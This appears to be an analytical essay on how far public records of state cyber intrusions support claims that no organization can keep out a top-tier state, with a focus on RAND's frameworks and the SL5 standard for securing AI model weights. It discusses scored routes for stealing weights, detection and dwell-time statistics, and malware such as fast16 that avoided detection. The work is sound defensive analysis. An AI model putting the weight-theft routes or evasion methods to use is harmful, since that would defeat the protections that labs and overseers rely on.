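# What Publicly Known State Breaches Can and Cannot Show About Keeping a State Out

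## What a state intrusion is and how the public learns of it

A state intrusion is unauthorized access to an organization's computer systems by a government or by people working for one. Intelligence services, military units and hired contractors carry out these intrusions, usually to read or copy information, but sometimes to gain access they could later use to disrupt a system. Their targets include ministries, armed forces, telephone companies, research laboratories and software firms whose products run on other people's machines. In 2020, for example, intruders whom the US government identified as Russian operatives reached many organizations through the American software company SolarWinds.

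The public learns of only some of these operations, mostly from victims, governments, security firms and journalists, and in a few cases from leaked documents. People often cite this public record as proof that no organization can keep out a leading state. How well it supports that claim depends partly on how cases get into it.

An intrusion begins when someone gains access without permission, even if that person takes nothing and no one notices. A breach is an intrusion in which the intruder reaches or takes information the organization meant to protect. A spy who gets into the server behind a ministry's public website, and no further, has intruded without causing a breach. Official definitions are looser. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *intrusion* entry also covers attempts to gain access, and the *Privacy Breach* entry covers cases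 in which an outsider only "potentially accesses" data. A tally built on those definitions mixes failed attempts with successful ones, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often attackers succeed.

Some states are far better at intrusion than others. A top-tier state attacker is one of the few able to run the most expensive operations, which combine hacking with spies, physical entry and tampering with equipment or software before it reaches the target. Such a state can afford a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them, so the maker has had zero days to prepare a repair. A hardened network is defended well beyond ordinary commercial practice, for example by isolating it from the internet. Organizations can test their defences with a red team, which NIST describes as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack.

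### RAND's two scales

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published two matching scales in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both scales. The first scale grades operations by their resources, from operational capacity 1 (OC1) to OC5. An OC1 operation is roughly a lone amateur with several days and up to $1,000. An OC4 operation is about what 100 experienced people from several fields could do in a year with up to $10 million and a state's infrastructure and legal cover. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, years to work, and up to $1 billion. The second scale grades defences.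 A system at security level 4 (SL4) can likely thwart most OC4 operations. The claim for SL5 is weaker, that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

The first scale grades operations, so the same country can appear at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A company that a leading state steals from in passing therefore faces a much less capable operation than a company at the top of that state's list. Most of what a leading state does falls below OC5, and so, presumably, does most of what the public knows about. To get these grades, RAND reduced funding, staff, skill and prior access to a single scale, and it relied on expert judgment to match defences to the grades, so the scales are more useful as a shared vocabulary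 than as a measurement.

### Five steps into the record

An intrusion reaches the public record by passing five steps:

1. It happens. Someone working for a state gets in.
2. Someone detects it: the victim's own staff, a security firm, a friendly government.
3. Someone recognises it as a state's work. This judgment is called attribution. An intrusion that fails here goes down as ordinary crime or stays unexplained.
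4. Someone publishes it.
5. Someone records it, by entering it in a database or list from which analysts later count.

Ordinary cyber incidents enter databases through a similar series of steps. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) summarises an earlier account by Romanosky in which an incident occurs and is then detected, reported and recorded. A state intrusion must also be recognised as a state's work, which is not required for recording a theft of credit cards.

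The public may not learn of an incident even where a government requires victims to report it. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, had to send freedom-of-information requests to British regulators to learn that operators of essential services had reported 30 cybersecurity incidents under mandatory rules in 2024. The drinking-water regulator for England and Wales would not describe the kinds of attack on its sector, citing national security. The rules apply to incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of a service, so they would not cover a spy who copies documents without interrupting the service.

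A publicly known intrusion can be missing from some public sources. Hajizada and Moore's *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* examined this for companies listed on US stock exchanges. News reports collected by the volunteer site Hackmageddon covered 110 attacks on such companies between 2017 and 2022. Only 46 of these appeared in the companies' annual filings, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission had asked firms to disclose significant cyber incidents. Conversely, in a sample of 1,300 firms, 20 filings disclosed an attack, and the news collection contained only five of those. Plain intrusions, which involved neither a data breach nor ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), were the worst covered, with 11 of 13 appearing in only one source. That group is small, but it is probably the one that most resembles espionage.

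People who compile lists of incidents also differ over what counts as one case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), gives a malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims. An analyst could enter the SolarWinds operation once, or once for each organization the intruders reached. One honest list of state intrusions can therefore be many times longer than another.

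### The recording probability

The recording probability, *d*, is the chance that an intrusion which happened ends up in the public record. It is the product of the chances at the last four steps:

*d* = P(detected) × P(recognised | detected) × P(published | recognised) × P(recorded | published)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier steps. The first step has no factor because *d* concerns only intrusions that happened. The conditions are easy to overlook. A security firm may truthfully report that it publishes most of the state intrusions it recognises, yet publish only a small fraction of those that happened, because its percentage excludes intrusions that nobody detected or recognised.

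The steps can happen in a different order. Newspapers sometimes report an intrusion months before anyone names a culprit. The product is the same as long as each factor is conditional on the ones already multiplied in. Leaked papers are an exception, because a document from the attacker's own files can expose an intrusion that no defender noticed. The formula leaves out this contribution to *d*.

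The losses mount quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state carries out 400 intrusions over some years, and the chances at the four steps are 50%, 50%, 40% and 90%.

| Step | Chance of passing (invented) | Intrusions left |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | | 400 |
| Someone detects it | 50% | 200 |
| Someone recognises it as a state's work | 50% | 100 |
| Someone publishes it | 40% | 40 |
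| Someone records it | 90% | 36 |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.09, so *d* is 9%. The public record therefore misses 91% of the intrusions, although none of the four chances is below 40%. A reader who has only the 36 known cases must divide by *d* to estimate the total, which gives 36 ÷ 0.09 = 400 intrusions.

The accuracy of the total depends on the guess at *d*. If defenders detect a quarter of intrusions instead of half, the same 36 cases imply 800 intrusions. If all four chances are a fifth lower than supposed, *d* falls below 4% and the total rises to nearly 1,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four chances rather than from luck. If *d* were exactly 9% and the 400 intrusions were independent of each other, the record would include between about 25 and 47 of them 19 times out of 20.

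Nobody can work out the true value of *d* from the public record alone, because the record omits cases that never became public. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that about 3% of cyber incidents of all kinds become public. At that rate, 36 public cases would imply 1,200 in total. The rate for state operations could well be higher or lower, because state intruders try harder than most criminals to stay hidden, but security firms also try harder to find them. The 3% estimate is a reason to take small values of *d* seriously, but little more than that.

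### Selection effects

*d* varies from one intrusion to the next, which produces a selection effect: the known cases are not drawn evenly from all cases. If *d* were the same for every intrusion, the known cases would be a small but fair sample. An analyst could then divide their number by *d* to estimate the total, and could trust the proportions that involved stolen passwords, zero-days or hardened networks.

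Suppose, for example, that a company runs ten buses one morning, nine with five passengers each and one with 50. A reporter who questions all 95 passengers will find that more than half rode a packed bus, though nine of the ten buses were nearly empty. Everyone answers truthfully, but the crowded bus has more passengers to question.

Something similar happens with AI incidents that make the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports hold too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, diffuse ones. A capable spy aims for slow, quiet intrusions, and their lower chance of passing each step compounds across the four factors of *d*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a top-priority operation has half the ordinary chance of passing each of the four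 steps. Its *d* is then one sixteenth of 9%, or a little under 0.6%. A hundred such operations would leave about half a case on the record on average, so the public would usually know of one or none. Their absence from the record would then be weak evidence that such operations are rare.

Survivorship bias comes from seeing only the cases that passed some filter. A sixty-year-old kitchen mixer that still runs is weak evidence that factories once built sturdier mixers, because the ones that burned out were thrown away decades ago. Similarly, an organization with no known breach may have excellent defences, but it may also never have been targeted by a capable state, or have been breached without anyone noticing. A list of organizations that have kept states out would mix all three if it were based on clean public histories.

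The list of known breaches also includes only operations that succeeded. The same problem affects the catalogue of AI agent failures, where "controls that hold are seldom reported", as *The Agent Incident Registry* puts it. Dividing by *d* does not correct for this, because it recovers only the intrusions that happened, not the attempts that failed. Mengesha and colleagues note more generally that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much exposure there was, and how often exposure led to harm. For intrusions, the number of known cases is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times *d*.

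The 400 invented intrusions might be the successes among 500 attempts, a success rate of 80%, or among 4,000, a rate of 10%. With *d* at 9%, the public sees 36 cases either way. People who cite the record usually have a narrower rate in mind than the average over all a state's targets, most of which have ordinary defences and face ordinary operations. They are thinking of one well-defended organization that a top-tier state has made a priority and is prepared to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars to get into. What do the known cases show about such an organization?

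## The claim that no organization can keep out a top-tier state, and the evidence offered for it

The claim that no organization can keep out a top-tier state can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A top-tier state can get into some machine or account at any organization | An organization with nothing such a state could get into |
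| Chosen asset | A top-tier state can take one particular asset that its owner guards well | A well-guarded asset that such a state tried hard to take and could not |
| No defence | No defence, at any cost, would stop a top-tier state | A defence, existing or buildable, that stops most such attempts |

Each version of the claim in the table is stronger than the one above it. If no defence could stop a state, that state could take any asset it chose, and it would have to get in to do so. Evidence that a state can get in gives little support to the other versions, because an intrusion need not lead to a breach.

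A large organization's size alone makes entry likely. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and a well-written phishing email has a one in a thousand chance of fooling each of them. The chance that it fools at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, without any zero-days or spies. If only five employees can reach the asset the sender wants, the chance of fooling at least one of them is about 0.5%. Neither figure estimates a top-tier state's chances, because such a state has better tools than email, but entry can clearly be much easier than theft.

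"Can" also doesn't specify how often attempts succeed. If each of a state's operations against an asset has a 40% chance of success, any one attempt will probably fail, but three independent attempts have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of at least one success. Two people who agree on the 40% figure could still disagree over whether the state "can" take the asset.

### Firms that "don't yet know"

The best-known form of the claim dates from 2011. Dmitri Alperovitch, then vice president for threat research at the security firm McAfee, had investigated an espionage campaign called Operation Shady RAT (a RAT is a remote access tool, software for controlling someone else's computer). SecurityWeek reported that he divided the "Fortune Global 2000", presumably *Forbes* magazine's ranking of the 2,000 largest public companies, into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know".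 People can easily repeat the line without mentioning the ranking, which makes it seem to cover every organization.

McAfee had identified 72 victims, including governments and an Olympic committee, and had seen many more in the logs that it could not name. Even if all 72 had been on the list of 2,000, they would have made up only 3.6% of it. Alperovitch extrapolated to the rest from these victims and from other investigations, some of them never made public. His prediction also covered companies that intruders had not yet reached but soon would. Hardly any evidence could count against it, since a company that finds no intruder on its network can be placed among those that do not yet know they have been breached.

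Critics at the time called the intrusions routine. Alperovitch replied, in iTnews' *McAfee says nothing shady about Shady RAT*, that people rather than automated programs had carried them out and had adapted to each target's defences. If the critics were right, ordinary methods were enough to get into dozens of large organizations, and we learn little from the campaign about the best attackers. If Alperovitch was right, determined people can get into most places, but this doesn't show that they can take the most valuable secrets once inside. A count of compromised organizations does not separate those that lost such secrets from those that lost a few mailboxes.

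### The Defense Science Board's grounds

Two years later, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a more careful statement. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the task force concluded that it was "impossible to completely defend against the most sophisticated cyber attacks". Its 24 members had worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings.

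They gave several reasons, including that adversaries had already penetrated the Defense Department's networks. The department's own red teams could also disrupt or beat its forces in exercises fairly easily, using attack tools that anyone could download, and the department neglected the routine upkeep of its systems.

These are good reasons to think that the department defended itself badly, but weaker reasons to think that a good defence would fail. The task force extrapolated that if a few clever people could do so much damage in a few days with free tools, a determined adversary with money and time could do far more. That is surely true of the same networks, but it does not follow that a state would also get into a network that had stopped the free tools.

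The exercises also measured disruption rather than theft. Red teams disrupted missions so badly that organisers typically had to reset the exercise and continue without the intrusion. Stopping a force from operating is a different task from quietly copying a guarded file, and a defence against one may not help much against the other.

Two cases the task force described come closer to the chosen-asset version of the claim. In 2008, someone compromised the department's classified networks with an infected flash drive. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters that Soviet technicians had modified got into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. The Americans learned of this only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service. They then needed several months to recover the machines and find the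 modification, with about 25 engineers working six days a week and X-raying the parts. These cases show that a state can reach guarded places, but the task force did not discuss how often states try and fail.

The highest of the task force's six attacker tiers, Tier VI, resembles OC5. It describes a state that combines hacking with spies and physical access, and can run many such operations at once. The task force wrote that one might argue such a state could penetrate "most any target" given enough time, though doing so would be expensive. It also observed that the strongest states use the simplest method that will work, to avoid exposing their better ones. We should therefore expect the public record to be full of simple methods whether or not those states could have managed something harder.

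The task force did not accept the no-defence version, and its main advice makes little sense if that version is true. It thought that protecting every military system from the top tiers was "neither feasible nor affordable", so it recommended protecting a few. For example, the Air Force might isolate 20 aircraft from the rest of a fleet of hundreds. The task force compared the problem with the German submarine threat in the Second World War, which the Allies contained without eliminating. It could not say how well the isolated forces would withstand an attack, because it had found no metric that would predict a system's security. No one had assessed most of the US nuclear deterrent end to end against a top-tier cyber attack, either.

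### What RAND meant by "currently not feasible"

The usual authority on this question for AI companies is RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. RAND wrote that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". That judgment applies to models connected to the internet, as a model must be if customers are to use it online, and to security as it stood in 2024. RAND thought the missing security measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

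In the body of the study, RAND narrowed the statement further, to defences built from off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. It judged SL5 out of reach at the time and expected that an organization would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. But its list of SL5 measures excluded any that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The study therefore supports the chosen-asset version for online models with the defences of 2024, but not the no-defence version, since RAND evidently thought people could build SL5.

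The judgment comes mainly from experts. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 of them:

- 8 senior security staff at leading AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at such companies
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations
- 6 government specialists in information security
- 6 prominent security experts from industry
- 2 experts on insider threats

The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways someone might steal weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They searched for evidence that attackers had succeeded with each method in the real world, and such evidence was the main basis for including a method. A method could also qualify if several experts testified to successes that had never become public. The researchers included some AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought them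 new but likely to work.

This is a sensible way for a company to list what to defend against, because one known success proves that a route can work. But the list, like the record of known breaches, leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

We can learn little from the list about how often attacks succeed. If attackers try a route *n* times and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A route that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and a route that works 90% of the time has a 99% chance in two. Both would probably end up on the list. Three hundred attempts is plausible, since RAND cites a newspaper's count of 231 US operations in 2011 alone. Many successes stay secret, so it would take more attempts to produce a public example, but states have been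 trying for decades.

### RAND's scores

RAND's probabilities come from a separate step, in which experts judged how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that a 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Route | OC3 (criminal groups, insiders) | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
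| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network isolated from the internet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defeating the physical security of hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Planting backdoors in access-control products | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An OC5 operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, but RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with the basic security of SL1. It adds a specific defence only where the route is about beating it, so the 4 for isolated networks is for an isolated network at an otherwise ordinary company. RAND also counts an attack as a success if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, and each score is for the most capable attacker in its class.

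The scores are also less precise than their bands suggest. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a rough centre of opinion. It discarded any score that known cases directly contradicted, such as a claim that a route was infeasible for a group that had already used it several times. That is reasonable, but in practice it mostly corrects experts who think a route too hard. Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded, so there is seldom evidence to correct an expert who thinks a route too easy.

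The scores also don't give a probability of theft, because they don't specify which steps are necessary and which are alternatives. At the middle of each band, a thief has a 70% chance of entering an isolated network and a 50% chance of defeating the hardware's physical security. If theft requires both steps and they are independent, the chance of success is 35%. If the thief has two such routes, independent of each other, the chance that at least one works is 58%.

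The SL5 benchmark is designed to make an attacker complete as many steps as possible. It calls for eight independent layers of security, against four at SL4 and two at SL3. An attacker with an 80% chance of beating each of eight independent layers would beat them all about 17% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so 0.4% of the time. Most of that benefit depends on the layers being independent. If one bribed administrator can switch off six of the eight, only two are left, and the attacker with a 50% chance at each gets through 25% of the time. The no-defence version of the claim may be most plausible here, because a state that can recruit insiders and tamper with suppliers has ways to defeat several layers at once.

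RAND's experts broadly agreed about attackers up to OC3. They diverged most on OC4 and OC5, and on routes outside ordinary hacking, such as spies, physical access and tampering with suppliers, which are the attackers and methods the claim is about. Some thought SL3 security was enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An expert in the study can be cited for either extreme, but neither is the study's overall conclusion. Some of the disagreement may exist because people who have seen classified operations cannot show the others what they saw.

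### What the interviewees said about secret operations

Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how common and how feasible advanced attacks are.

This is convincing about how often such operations happen. If "the vast majority" means 90%, ten publicly known operations of this kind would imply a hundred in total, not counting any that even these experts had never heard of.

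The case on feasibility is weaker, because it depends on how many of the hidden attacks succeeded. If most did, top-tier states are more dangerous than the public cases make them appear. But states also hide their failures, and many victims who catch an intruder early keep the attack secret. If 10 successes and 2 failures are public, and another 90 successes and 400 failures are secret, the apparent success rate is 83% but the true rate is about 20%. If only 10 failures were secret instead of 400, the true rate would be 89%. The interviewees did not give RAND figures that would distinguish these situations. They are also anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they know.

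Even so, the testimony makes the entry and chosen-asset versions somewhat more credible, because it removes the doubt raised by how few top-priority operations are publicly known. It adds little support for the no-defence version, because the secret attacks, like the public ones, faced existing defences, few if any of which were built to SL5.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a defence they believe "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the leading states. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit with about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The contributors include OpenAI's head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the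 Institute for Security and Technology describes the goal more boldly, as security that can withstand the most capable states.

The disagreement with RAND is smaller than it looks, because the standard gives up the internet connection. Its main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from work inside the lab and less from selling access to customers. Such a lab could afford to keep its best model offline. The main requirements are as follows:

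- The lab develops, trains and uses the model on a network with no outside connections.
- The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller zones inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
- The buildings follow part of the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, including entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another and shielding against stray radio signals.
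- Staff go through up to five levels of vetting. Critical operations on the protected models need two people's approval, and only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, under a two-person rule.
- The AI chips protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware.

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these measures to evaluate, because it works even if every other measure fails. RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. If a model's weights take up 5 terabytes, or 40 trillion bits, an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about 11 hours. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, the copy takes about 15 months, during which the defenders have many chances to notice. These figures are illustrative, and a thief could shorten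 the time by compressing the weights or copying a smaller model. A thief could also carry the weights out on a storage device, which is why the building rules and the two-person rule are needed.

The standard requires a lab to move anything above the data limit between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Some of the hardware is also not ready. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chipmakers leave physical attacks out of their security plans.

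They also say they do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a state, or whether a lab could reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data it brings in from outside. Their first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and a lab would need many others.

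The standard is a design that has not yet been shown to work. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building prototypes of mock data centres with leading AI labs, as part of an effort to make data centres secure against states by 2028. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, has since argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach that level. These people know the attackers well, and their willingness to plan for SL5 counts against the version of the claim that says no defence is possible, though they also have a stake in the project. Even complete success would allow some losses, because RAND defines SL5 as thwarting most top-priority operations, not all of them.

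How well a cap on outgoing data works also depends on the asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the ideas behind a model may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. A cap does not stop an employee from remembering such an idea and telling it to someone else.

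## Which intrusions are detected

Detection is the first factor in the recording probability *d*. Defenders notice some kinds of intrusion far more often than others, and they probably notice patient operations by the best attackers least often.

### How intrusions come to light

An intrusion can come to light through the victim's own monitoring, a security firm, a government spying on the attacker, a mistake by the attacker, or luck. A discovery often involves several of these.

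The victim that uncovered the SolarWinds campaign was itself a security firm, the American company FireEye. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told the US Congress that an alert in late November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered it. Up to that point, this was ordinary monitoring by a victim.

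The rest of the investigation took a security firm's skills. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on it over several weeks. After exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders got in, they took apart the firm's SolarWinds software and found malicious code in SolarWinds's updates. On 13 December, FireEye published signs of the intrusion that other organizations could search for. According to CyberScoop, the operation had breached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. Mandia testified that victims learned of it from law enforcement or from a business partner such as FireEye or Microsoft.

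Governments sometimes know about an intrusion before the victim does, because they watch foreign intelligence services. A tip from a friendly service, for example, exposed the modified typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow. Mandia said only a few government agencies and a handful of companies are in a position to know about a cyber attack first.

The discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor in 2024 depended on both a mistake and luck. XZ is a compression package that many Linux systems use, and someone had hidden code in two releases that appeared to open a way into servers. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the code slowed remote logins from 0.3 seconds to about 0.8. It also caused errors and crashes on some machines, which the code's makers tried to fix in the second release.

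Freund, a software developer who described himself as "not a security researcher", was not looking for intruders when he found the xz backdoor. He explained in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024) that he had been timing some software and wanted little else running on the machine. He noticed that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, and remembered an odd error from a few weeks earlier. The discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", he wrote. Few Linux systems had adopted the two releases containing the backdoor by then. Freund's report named no state, so the case shows that luck can lead to detection but is not evidence of what states do.

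### Wide campaigns are easier to find

When one victim discovers an intrusion and shares the signs, other organizations can search for them. Volexity, another security firm, used FireEye's published signs to tie the SolarWinds group to an intrusion at a US think tank earlier in 2020, as SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* reported. Detections therefore come in clusters, and an attacker who reaches many organizations runs a larger risk of being detected than one who reaches a few.

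Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of noticing an intrusion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one victim notices is then 87% for a campaign with 100 victims (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), about 6% for one with three victims, and 2% for one with a single victim, even though the defenders are equally good in each case. The public record should therefore overrepresent broad campaigns relative to operations against a single carefully chosen organization.

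Broad campaigns do help in estimating how often victims detect intrusions. Once investigators know what to look for, they can identify victims who noticed nothing, and so roughly count both successes and failures at detection. Mandia's testimony implies that very few of the 109 or so SolarWinds victims noticed unaided, though some may have seen something odd without working out what it was. Even if five noticed, the detection rate was below 5%. That may still overstate how often defenders in general detect intrusions, because there would probably be no count for a campaign that no victim noticed.

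### Mandiant's figures for 2025

The most widely cited figures on detection come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google Cloud company that investigates intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time (the time between an intruder's entry and detection) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired by foreign companies under false identities.

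Mandiant also recorded who first noticed each intrusion:

| Who brought it to light | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Attackers announce themselves mainly to demand money, which spies have no reason to do. Excluding the intrusions that attackers announced, victims found about 60% and outsiders reported about 40%. An article on longform.social gives a median dwell time of 25 days for intrusions that outsiders reported and nine days for those that victims found.

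All these figures cover targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025. They leave out intrusions that nobody found and those that the victim's own staff or another firm handled. They also reflect crime more than espionage, since financially motivated groups made up 41% of the attackers Mandiant saw that year and espionage groups 16%.

The 52% is the victims' share of the intrusions that came to light, not the chance that an organization will notice an intruder. Suppose there were 1,000 intrusions, of which victims noticed 52, outsiders reported 34, attackers announced 14 and nobody found the other 900. Mandiant's percentages would be the same, but victims would have noticed only about 5% of all intrusions. The 52% is therefore compatible with the very small share of SolarWinds victims who seem to have noticed by themselves.

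### What a median dwell time leaves out

Dwell time ends at detection, so an undetected intrusion has no dwell time to report, and any median of reported times leaves out the longest stays.

The median time to detection among discovered intrusions understates the median for all intrusions, because it leaves out those never found. Suppose a state carries out 100 intrusions and defenders eventually find 60. If all 100 are ranked by how long they stayed undetected, with the 40 never found ranked last, the true median is at about the 50th, which is about the 83rd percentile of the 60 detected cases. An analyst who sees only those 60 would report the 30th as the median, although only 30% of all the intrusions had been detected within that time.

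We can express this in days if we assume a distribution for how long the detected cases took to discover. The table uses an exponential distribution with Mandiant's median of 122 days, in which discoveries are most frequent at first and then fall by the same proportion each day.

| Intrusions never found, out of 100 | Position of the true median among detected cases | True median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | 122 days |
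| 20 | 63rd percentile | 173 days |
| 40 | 83rd percentile | 315 days |
| 60 | None | More than half are never found |

The last row matters most for top-tier attackers. If defenders find fewer than half of a group's intrusions, the typical one is never detected, however short the reported median dwell time is. The figures in the middle rows are probably too low if very long stays are more common than the exponential curve implies. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, software that gives an intruder a hidden way back in, dwell time averaged 393 days.

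These numbers measure time to detection, which can be very different from the time an intruder spends inside. An intruder who copies one file and leaves after two days may never be noticed. Ranked by time to detection, that intrusion would be among the longest, even though the intruder left quickly.

The reported times may also be too short for the intrusions that defenders find. Mandiant warns that many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they cannot work out how a long-staying intruder first got in. Investigators who date the entry from the earliest surviving evidence may place it months or years too late.

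Better detection can even raise the median stay. If defenders in the example found 20 of the 40 missing intrusions after very long stays, the median among detected intrusions would move from the 30th-shortest stay to the 40th. Mandiant says that the rise from 11 days to 14 probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean cases. That could mean more spying, better detection of it, or both.

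### Tools that stayed hidden for more than a decade

Long-hidden tools are the best public evidence on how long a top attacker can escape notice. In February 2015, the Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed the most advanced attackers it had seen. Its report *Equation Group* (2015) traced their operations back to 2001, and perhaps to 1996, so they had been active for at least 13 years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* entry notes a common belief that a state sponsored the group, with the US National Security Agency as the suspect.

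Kaspersky found the Equation Group while analysing spyware from a computer in the Middle East. Five other groups had spyware on the machine, and researchers studying one of these programs found a component that belonged to none of the five. The Equation Group might have stayed hidden for longer if it had been the only intruder there.

Kaspersky had blocked the group's attacks before without recognising who was behind them. In December 2008 it blocked a worm from the group, a program that spreads by itself. In March 2013 its software blocked an attack on someone browsing an online forum and gave it a generic label. This shows that ordinary security products sometimes stop a leading attacker, and that the failed attack can look like routine crime in the logs.

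Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims, but it assumed that the total was probably in the tens of thousands because the group's tools could delete themselves. If there were 20,000, Kaspersky had seen 2.5% of them. Serial numbers inside some of the tools rose by about 2,000 a month in 2008. If each step was one infection, the 500 known victims equaled about a week of infections at that rate. Both estimates are uncertain, since Kaspersky assumed the total and did not know exactly what the serial numbers counted. But both suggest that even a well-resourced firm that was looking for the group had found only a small part of its activity.

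The group seems to have kept its best tools for a few targets. One component could rewrite the built-in software of a hard drive, so the infection survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Kaspersky found only a few victims of it and concluded that the group probably saved it for the most valuable targets. If that is typical, defenders have the fewest chances to detect the methods an OC5 operation would most likely use.

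A sabotage tool called fast16 stayed unexplained for even longer. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates its main parts to 2005. The tool altered the results of high-precision calculations, such as engineering and physics simulations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone uploaded part of it in October 2016 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. Nobody publicly described what the tool did until April 2026. By then it was obsolete, because its sabotage component does not work on Windows 7 or later.

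Before spreading to other machines, fast16 checked for common security products and normally went ahead only if it found none, so it tended to avoid the machines best able to detect it. Researchers worked out its likely targets from the programs it was built to tamper with, but they could not identify a victim this way. Analysts can therefore say that the tool existed, but not how many intrusions it was used in.

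These cases show that a leading attacker can work against many targets for a decade or more before anyone publicly describes it. We can't tell from them how many other groups have done the same, because we know only about those that eventually made a mistake or had bad luck. The Equation Group infected many machines, and an attacker who needed access to only one company would have left far fewer traces.

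### Has detection improved?

These examples are arguably out of date. The median dwell time in Mandiant's cases fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. Victims found 52% of the 2025 cases themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. Security firms have also had years to improve their tools and collect old attacks to compare with new ones.

The fall in median dwell time is weaker evidence of better detection than it looks, because the median also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose spies always stay for about 120 days before someone notices, and criminals for about 10. If spies' share of cases falls from 60% in one year to 16% in a later year, the median falls from about 120 days to about 10, although nobody has become better at catching either group. Ransomware lowers the median in this way because many ransomware criminals announce themselves.

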